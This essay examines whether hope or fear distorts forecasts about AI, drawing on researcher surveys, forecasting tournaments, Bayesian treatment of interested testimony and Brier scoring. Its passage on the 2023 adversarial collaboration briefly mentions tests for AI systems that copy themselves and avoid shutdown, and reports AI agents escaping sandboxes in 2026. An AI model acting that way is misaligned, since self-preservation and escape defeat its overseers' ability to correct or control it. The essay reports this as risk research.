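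The result counts against only one motive, the wish to live long enough to see AI. A researcher who wants funding, for example, may find twenty years a convenient forecast, because it is soon enough to interest people and late enough that few will remember it. Twenty years could also just be a round number that people choose when they have little idea. The predictions are old, so they are weak evidence about today's forecasters, who have far more capable systems to study.

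### When hopes and dates changed separately

Grace and her colleagues ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so we can see whether researchers' forecasts of AI's arrival changed along with their views of its value. They told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so the forecasts are of when machines could do every task.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median probability of an extremely good outcome | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
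|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 20% | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 10% | 5% |

Between 2016 and 2022 the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell by half, but the date moved by only one year. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved thirteen years earlier, while neither median changed. ChatGPT was released between those two surveys, and its performance seems to explain the earlier date much better than a sudden increase in hope does.

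This evidence is only indirect. Different people answered each survey, and the 2016 survey was much smaller. The probability of a good outcome also doesn't quite measure desire, since a researcher might want advanced AI while thinking it will probably go badly. Still, if the dates researchers forecast depended heavily on how good they expected AI to be, we would expect the dates and those expectations to move together at least once.

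The 2023 survey included a more direct measure of what people wanted. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27 per cent chose the current speed, and 38 per cent chose somewhat or much faster. Anyone with the individual answers could check whether the people who wanted faster progress also expected machines to do every task sooner. Any link would still be a correlation, but the preference and the forecast would both be about speed.

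Some groups with different interests gave similar answers. Researchers in industry probably have more money at stake than academics, but the median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome was only slightly higher, at 12.75 per cent against 10. How long people had worked in the field made no significant difference to when they expected high-level machine intelligence. If people became steadily more wishful as they spent more of their careers on AI, we might expect those who had worked on it longest to give earlier dates.

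Forecasts did differ by where researchers had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than the others. Their median probabilities were also higher for both an extremely good outcome (15 per cent, against 10 in North America) and extinction (10 per cent, against 5). Desire alone is unlikely to explain why they expected AI sooner and also thought it more likely to kill everyone. They may have expected a more powerful technology.

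### Wording can matter as much as motive

In a survey by Grace and colleagues, question wording changed forecasts by as much as people attribute to hope or fear. Some respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and others gave the probability that it would arrive within a given number of years. The first group's answers implied an even chance in 17 years, and the second group's in 34. Because respondents received one version or the other at random, the difference can't be due to what they wanted.

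They also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. The date by which this was judged to have an even chance of happening was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how machines could do every task by 2047 but not every occupation until almost seventy years later. The questions about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about those jobs may have brought more obstacles to mind.

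Someone who compares an AI executive's forecast with a sceptic's should check that both forecasters were answering the same question before looking for a motive. The executive may be predicting when machines could do a task in a laboratory, and the sceptic when most firms will have stopped paying people to do it. A difference of twenty years would then be unsurprising, even if both wanted the same outcome.

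How concerned people say they are about an outcome is an especially poor guide to how likely they think it is. In the 2023 survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. But as Grace and colleagues point out, concern can reflect how bad something would be as well as how likely it is, as can a rating of "high risk".

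### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Forecasters have often, but not always, underestimated AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of how well AI systems would do on four tests by the middle of 2022. The forecasters expected the best system to get about 13 per cent on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but it got about 50 per cent. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, but slightly overestimated progress on making image-recognition systems resistant to deliberately misleading pictures.

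AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a bigger surprise. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in the relevant fields gave an average chance of 8.6 per cent that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events in general, gave it 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists' estimate was almost four times the superforecasters', which is some evidence that their knowledge was useful and that they weren't merely selected for optimism. But one event can't show much, and both groups thought this one unlikely.

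Long-range forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When Grace and colleagues asked about 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. To count, a system must pass a demanding Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. By July 2026, the date on Metaculus's own list of questions was October 2032, slightly later than the year before.

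If AI gains an ability early, that doesn't by itself show that a forecast was wrong. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. If it could do so in 2025, that would fit their forecast, because anyone who gives an event a 50 per cent chance by 2028 must also give it some chance by 2025. We need many forecasts to find out whether forecasters are biased. If they give AI an even chance of being able to do each of 100 separate tasks by a certain date, and it can do 80 of them by then, they probably underestimated it, unless all the tasks depended on a single breakthrough.

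### Why underestimates don't reveal a motive

If a group of experts repeatedly underestimates what AI will be able to do, they may be in denial because they are afraid of it. They may also have assumed that progress would continue at its old rate, not known how much money companies were about to spend, or been reluctant to make a dramatic forecast that colleagues would laugh at. Each of these would produce the same low forecasts, so we can't tell from the forecasts alone which explanation is right.

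Simple wishful thinking also does not easily explain the underestimates. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought that high-level machine intelligence was more likely to be good than bad. If such researchers give dates that turn out to be too late, their error runs against their hopes. If we explained dates that were too late as protection against disappointment, and dates that were too early as wishful thinking, no result could count against the idea that desire is responsible.

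The same applies to overestimates. Critics often accuse AI companies of hype, and a company that predicts too much may have been trying to attract investors. But it may also have planned badly, as builders do when they underestimate how long a house will take. Better evidence would come from comparing the errors of people who have the same information but want different things. If those who hope for a result overestimate it, and those who dread it underestimate it by a similar amount, ignorance alone can't explain the difference.

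### An experiment that could isolate desire

A researcher could create such a difference by assigning stakes at random, as in the experiments with cards and basketball. For example, AI researchers could estimate the chance that the best system available in three months will score above 80 per cent on a new test. A coin flip would decide whether each researcher receives 200 pounds if the system passes or 200 pounds if it fails. A reliable difference between the two groups' estimates could not be due to knowledge, enthusiasm or choice of career.

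The organisers should promise to run the test whatever happens. The forecast would then be close to a judgement of feasibility, because nobody would have to guess whether anyone would try. They should also exclude forecasters who could affect the result, such as employees of the company that makes the system.

A stake in an outcome makes people pay attention to it as well as want it, which was the problem with the World Cup experiment. To separate these effects, the organisers could give a third group money and take back 200 pounds of it if the system passed. This group would think about a pass as much as the people who stood to gain from one, but would want the system to fail. If they gave a pass a lower probability than the people who stood to gain, attention alone could not explain the difference.

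Rewarding accuracy would also help, but participants might then understate the probability of the result that pays them, as insurance. The organisers could prevent this by tossing a coin after everyone has answered to decide whether each person receives the stake or the accuracy prize. A participant's estimate would then affect her payment only if she was being paid for accuracy.

The study would have to be fairly large. In the 2007 meta-analysis, desire raised probability estimates for realistic events by about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size by the usual statistical standard, with one estimate from each person, the number needed in each group is about:

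2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

Three groups would require nearly 1,200 AI researchers, less than half the number who answered the 2023 survey. Asking each person about several tests could reduce the number needed.

A prize of 200 pounds is trivial compared with a career, a fortune or the survival of humanity, so the experiment might miss the effects of stronger desires. Researchers could study larger stakes using the lotteries by which some science funders choose among applications they judge equally good. If an AI funder held such a lottery, researchers could ask all the applicants for forecasts before the draw and again a week later, when the winners would have much more to gain from the method they had proposed but would have learned little more about it. If the winners became more confident that their method would work and the losers did not, new knowledge would be an unlikely explanation.

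## How should a forecast be weighed when its author wants or fears the outcome?

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with AI researchers, so people who hear a forecast from someone with a stake in it must judge for themselves how much the stake matters. Many treat it as a reason to ignore the forecast. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called AI leaders irresponsible for scaring the public and suspected them of hidden motives. Huang has a motive too, because companies train many of the most powerful AI models on Nvidia's chips.

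### Who gains from saying that AI is close or dangerous?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, argued that people exaggerate how soon AGI will arrive because near dates attract money. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years, and his Human Brain Project later won an enormous European grant. By 2019 nobody had simulated one. Taylor thought that fear of a rival's lead has the same effect. Japan's ambitious AI project of the 1980s prompted other countries to spend more on AI, and then largely failed. She called the pressure towards short timelines a scam, though she thought it often works without anyone consciously lying.

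Taylor admitted that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing. So she was explaining why people held a belief she had already rejected on other grounds. A reader who hadn't rejected it would learn little from the explanation about whether it was true. AI has since advanced much faster than many sceptics expected in 2019. Money may still have influenced the forecasts, but a forecast can suit its author and still be right.

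Critics of a technology can also exaggerate its powers. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) credits Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, with introducing the idea of "criti-hype" in 2021, meaning criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. For example, someone who warns that governments will use emotion-reading software to control whole populations assumes that the software can read emotions. Meanwhile, an employer may be rejecting job applicants because of software that can't read emotions. Whether the warning is criti-hype therefore depends on how well the software works, and we can't learn that from the critic's motives.

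In 2026 critics often accused AI companies of using fear as advertising. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, then released it without any disaster. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* accepts that AI executives have some legitimate concerns, but adds that excitement would help Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares, and that a slower pace would suit companies struggling to finance and build data centres. Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* reports Huang's theory that some companies asking for a slowdown want protection from legal liability.

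The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports the investor Gavin Baker's complaint that Amodei's warnings have fed a public backlash against data centres. Baker wants him to be a more positive advocate for the industry. If Baker is right, that counts against the theory that the warnings are meant to advertise AI. They might still help Anthropic while hurting everyone else, but showing that would require evidence of what customers and investors did because of them.

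The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* says that AI leaders often raise huge sums soon after issuing ominous warnings. This is some evidence that the warnings help them raise money. But a company with a powerful new model has reason both to warn people about it and to raise money for the next one, so the timing doesn't show that investors invested because of the warning.

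### Who gains from denying the danger?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the opposite accusation in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He complained that AI researchers had put a great deal of effort into "various forms of denial" when they should have been debating the risk. He was especially surprised by a report in which prominent researchers said that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

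Russell suspected tribalism. He thought the researchers felt that outsiders were attacking AI, and defended the field by saying it would never achieve its own goals. If he was right, this was a modern case of the "Heads in the Sand" objection. However, the report's sentence was about a race of superhuman robots, which is a narrower idea than a machine that can think as well as a person.

Most of Russell's article is about arguments, not motives. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell's reply is a good one whatever Ng's motives were. He said that the right time to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take, as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it.

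Russell also quotes Oren Etzioni, then the head of an AI research institute, who attributed warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to the fear that new technology has always aroused. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that other critics have accused Musk of warning about AI to increase his sales or win the race to build it. Critics have dismissed the same warnings as products of both fear and self-interest, though these motives would usually lead people to behave quite differently.

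### Accusations that fit either side

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the most popular accusation is that big AI companies want the government to ban their smaller rivals. He calls this and the stories about marketing "clearly false". One of his reasons is that experts without a company to promote are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Similar questions have produced lower figures. But his point holds as long as many academics are worried and have nothing to sell, even if they are less worried than executives.

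His other main reason is that the company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

If the leaders of an AI company thought AI was dangerous before the company existed, its marketing needs can't have caused that opinion. Their earlier view is good evidence that they didn't invent the danger to sell their products, but weaker evidence that business has no influence on what they say now. Someone may sincerely fear AI and still emphasise the dangers their own company is best placed to prevent, or prefer regulations that would be hardest on smaller rivals.

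Alexander mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, a famous AI researcher who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth 3 billion dollars. This is the accusation of self-interest again, but made against someone offering reassurance instead of a warning. An AI company may gain from playing up the danger if that makes its product sound powerful, and from playing it down if that keeps regulators away. A research institute that advises governments on new technologies also benefits when people think those technologies are dangerous. If a critic would have called a company's warning "hype" and its reassurance "a cover-up", he would have found a motive either way, so finding one is not evidence about whether the danger is real.

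This reply shows only that it is too easy to find a motive, not that the motives on the two sides are equally strong or cancel out. The seller of a house has a reason to overstate its value and the buyer to understate it, but one may still be much closer to the truth. To find out which, we could inspect the house or check how far each tends to exaggerate.

### Checking an argument and trusting a speaker

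Suppose the founder of a fusion company says her reactor will work and hands over her calculations. If a physicist checks them and finds no mistake, it doesn't matter that the founder would get rich if the reactor worked, because the calculations would be equally sound if someone with no shares had done them. But if the founder only says "I've seen the results, and it will work", we have to rely on her honesty and judgement, and her shares are a reason to rely on them less.

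Most people can't check calculations about fusion, so they have to trust somebody. They would do better to trust a physicist than the founder of a fusion company, provided the physicist hasn't also invested.

A motive can also affect which facts a speaker mentions. If the reactor has passed 3 of 20 tests and the founder accurately describes only those 3, everything she says is true, but her listeners will be far too optimistic. Her motive is therefore a reason to ask how many tests there were, even for listeners who believe her. Likewise, when a campaigner describes the three most frightening things that AI systems have done, it is worth asking how many cases the campaigner chose from.

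### What an interested speaker's word is worth

Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.3 that the reactor is feasible before the founder says anything. He thinks she would call it feasible with probability 0.9 if it were and 0.6 if it weren't, because she needs investors. When she says that it is feasible, his credence should become:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

An engineer with no stake in the company might also say "feasible" with probability 0.9 if that were true, but only 0.2 if it were false. Her saying so would raise the reader's credence from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66.

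| Speaker | Credence if she says "feasible" | Credence if she says "infeasible" |
|---|---|---|
| Founder (0.9 if true, 0.6 if false) | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Engineer (0.9 if true, 0.2 if false) | 0.66 | 0.05 |

When a founder praises her company's reactor, her motive makes her testimony weaker, but it still counts slightly in the reactor's favour. It would count against the reactor only if she were more likely to praise one that didn't work than one that did. Someone who becomes more sceptical of a technology each time a company praises it is usually making a mistake.

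If the founder says that the reactor is infeasible, she is speaking against her own interest. The probability that she would say so is 0.1 if it is feasible and 0.4 if it isn't, so her statement multiplies the odds against the reactor by 4, whereas her praise multiplied the odds in its favour by only 1.5. With these figures, the engineer's "infeasible" is stronger evidence than the founder's, since it multiplies the odds against the reactor by 8. But a founder might hardly ever call a feasible reactor infeasible. If the probability of that were 0.01 instead of 0.1, her statement would multiply the odds against the reactor by 40.

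Founders rarely make such announcements and are more likely to stop mentioning the reactor. If the founder used to praise it at every meeting and has gone quiet, her silence is evidence of the same kind.

A speaker's interest isn't always clear. An AI company's warning that its product is dangerous sounds like an admission, since it invites regulation. But The Straits Times points to studies in which people found an argument more persuasive when it acknowledged its own weaknesses, especially if they were educated or sceptical. If warnings make a company seem trustworthy and its product seem powerful, we should discount them as we would a founder's claims, rather than give them the extra weight we give an admission.

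When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Astral Codex Ten, he probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. Few people would give up that much to advertise a company they were leaving, so he was very likely sincere. But sincere people can be wrong, like the shipowner in Clifford's example, who sincerely believed his ship was safe before it sank. How much Coxon's sincerity should count depends on how often worried insiders turn out to be right.

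Agreement among several people may be weaker evidence than it seems. If five founders judged the reactor's prospects independently and all called it feasible, the odds would be multiplied by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the reader's credence would rise from 0.3 to about 0.76. But if all five were repeating the same report, his credence should rise only to 0.39, as it would after hearing one of them.

Where possible, the figures for a speaker should come from her record. The most important is how often she called something feasible when it wasn't. Calculating it requires knowing about all the failed projects she was asked about, including the ones she correctly dismissed. People seldom have such a record, so they guess, and they are tempted to guess a rate of 0.6 for a speaker whose conclusion they dislike and 0.2 for one whose conclusion they welcome. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because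 he sells AI should apply a similar discount to Huang because he sells the chips.

### Checking one's own judgement

People can also check their own forecasts for the influence of desire or fear by estimating how likely an outcome is before thinking about how good or bad it would be. Russo and Corbin's baseball study gives this method only limited support, since the order of the questions made a difference only for fans who had first done the hard puzzle. Someone who has spent years hoping for advanced AI will also find it difficult to estimate its prospects as though the question were new. An organisation can separate the two judgements more fully by giving them to different people. A ministry could ask engineers whether a weapon would work, without telling them whether the minister wants it, and ask other people whether to build it.

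Another check is to ask whether the same evidence would convince the forecaster if they feared the outcome instead of wanting it, or the reverse. Suppose a woman who longs for a cancer cure reads that a drug has shrunk tumours in mice, and concludes that a cure is close. She could imagine an equally good study in which a food she loves caused tumours in mice. If she would dismiss that study because people aren't mice, she should be more cautious about the drug.

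In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students with strong views about the death penalty read about research on whether executions deter murder. Such students tend to judge whichever study supports their side to be better conducted, and to end up more convinced than before. Asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible didn't help. But the bias largely disappeared when the experimenters told them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

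A specific question worked where a general appeal to be fair did not, perhaps because biased people already think they are being fair. But the students were judging studies that someone had given them. The question may help less with a forecast about the distant future, where people also choose which evidence to look at.

Considering the opposite is a broader version of the same method, in which people look for reasons they might be wrong. In an experiment, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) found that people became less overconfident about their answers to general-knowledge questions when they had to write down reasons against them. But the method can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to think of ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it hard and judged the actual outcome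 more inevitable than those asked for two. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. So an optimist about fusion should probably stop at two or three good reasons why it might fail.

Base rates give people a starting point that doesn't depend on their hopes. Someone judging whether an experimental drug will succeed can start with the share of similar drugs that did. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, volunteers who had about an hour's training in base rates and other methods were roughly 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than volunteers without it. The result doesn't show how much the training reduced the influence of desire, because it was meant to improve forecasting in general.

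Base rates are not always the best guide on their own. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) cites a study of 25-year forecasts about world politics. On at least some kinds of question, experts were more accurate than someone who extended past rates, though they were much less accurate than they had been in forecasts of two years or less. People also have to decide which past events to count, and those who hope for an outcome can choose a group in which it was common.

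### Why an honest probability gets the best score

With scored forecasts, people can find out whether any of these methods is working for them. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that is now widely used:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who gave rain a chance of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

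Suppose a forecaster's real credence is c, but she reports r. By her own lights, her expected score is:

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c)

Her choice of report affects (r − c)² but not the last part, c(1 − c). Since (r − c)² is smallest when r = c, she expects the best (lowest) score from reporting what she believes. If her credence is 0.3, she expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.3 and 0.30 from exaggerating to 0.6.

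Some scoring rules reward a forecaster for misreporting her belief. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, and she believes the event has a probability of 0.3. Her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 if she reports 0.3, but only 0.30 if she reports 0. She would do better to say that the event is impossible, although she doesn't believe it.

The Brier score rewards people for reporting their credence honestly, but their credence may still be wishful. A man whose hopes have convinced him the chance is 0.6 will report 0.6 and expect to do well. Even in experiments that paid people for accuracy, threats affected what they thought they saw. A founder who knows the chance is 0.3 may also accept a worse score if reporting 0.6 brings in investors.

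Scores are most useful when people keep a record of them and look for patterns. Suppose a forecaster gave a chance of 0.6 to each of 100 outcomes, 50 that she wanted and 50 that she dreaded. If 30 of the dreaded outcomes happened but only 20 of the wanted ones, her forecasts were accurate for the dreaded outcomes but too high for the others, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. She then has evidence that hope is affecting her forecasts, and a rough idea of how much to correct for it.

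A few AI forecasts can already be scored, such as those about the Mathematical Olympiad from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Specialists gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. AI did reach that standard, so their Brier scores, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, are about 0.84 and 0.95. Both groups would have scored far better, at 0.25, with a forecast of 50 per cent.

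### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

Superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament also disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at 3 per cent. They had worked together for months and were rewarded for persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged enough with the arguments, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time.

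It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. The 11 in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to give a chance above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

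The collaboration lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Participants also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when discussions became hostile. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the collaboration, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

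The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
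| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The groups moved slightly closer together, but persuading each other was not the main reason. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The concerned group's final median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

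This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes people will agree once they understand each other. But the organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. Each group also had only 11 people, so one or two changes of mind could have shifted the medians noticeably.

### Why they still disagreed

Members of each group could summarise the other group's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones.

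One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments did. The concerned group said they would be less worried if years of progress went by without one. But learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The escapes by AI agents in 2026 are relevant but don't settle the question, because an agent that gets out of a sandbox hasn't shown that it can do all three things.

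The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. They also gave similar chances, 30 and 40 per cent, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

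Much of the disagreement was about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species, such as large mammals on most continents, that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Both are base rates, and the method of using base rates includes no rule for choosing which to start from. One concerned participant did lower their forecast after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct after humans appeared. The groups also differed in how far they trusted arguments with many theoretical steps.

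Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that motivated reasoning influenced the forecasts, but their study wasn't designed to test this. Presumably everyone in both groups wanted humanity to survive. That wish would have lowered everybody's forecast of the danger, so it can't easily explain why the forecasts were so far apart. Other wishes might explain the gap better. A researcher who has devoted her career to AI safety might not like to find that the danger is small, and a superforecaster who is proud of ignoring dramatic predictions might not like to find that it is large. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. This could be loyalty, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take such a change as a sign of new evidence.

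If most of the questions are settled by 2030, scores will show which group was better at forecasting AI in the short run. The main forecast will be much harder to test. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics' median will get an almost perfect Brier score, and the concerned group's will get 0.04. But a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 20 per cent chance also gives an 80 per cent chance to there being none. That outcome would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the sceptics' figure by only 0.9988 / 0.80, or about 1.25.

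The groups may be able to agree on what to do without settling the question. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1 per cent among the sceptics and 32 per cent in the concerned group. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster as to a 25 per cent chance, since both are far too high. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance is above half a per cent, both groups have reason to support it. They would need to resolve their disagreement only for a precaution with such serious drawbacks that it is worth taking at 32 per cent but not at 1 per cent.
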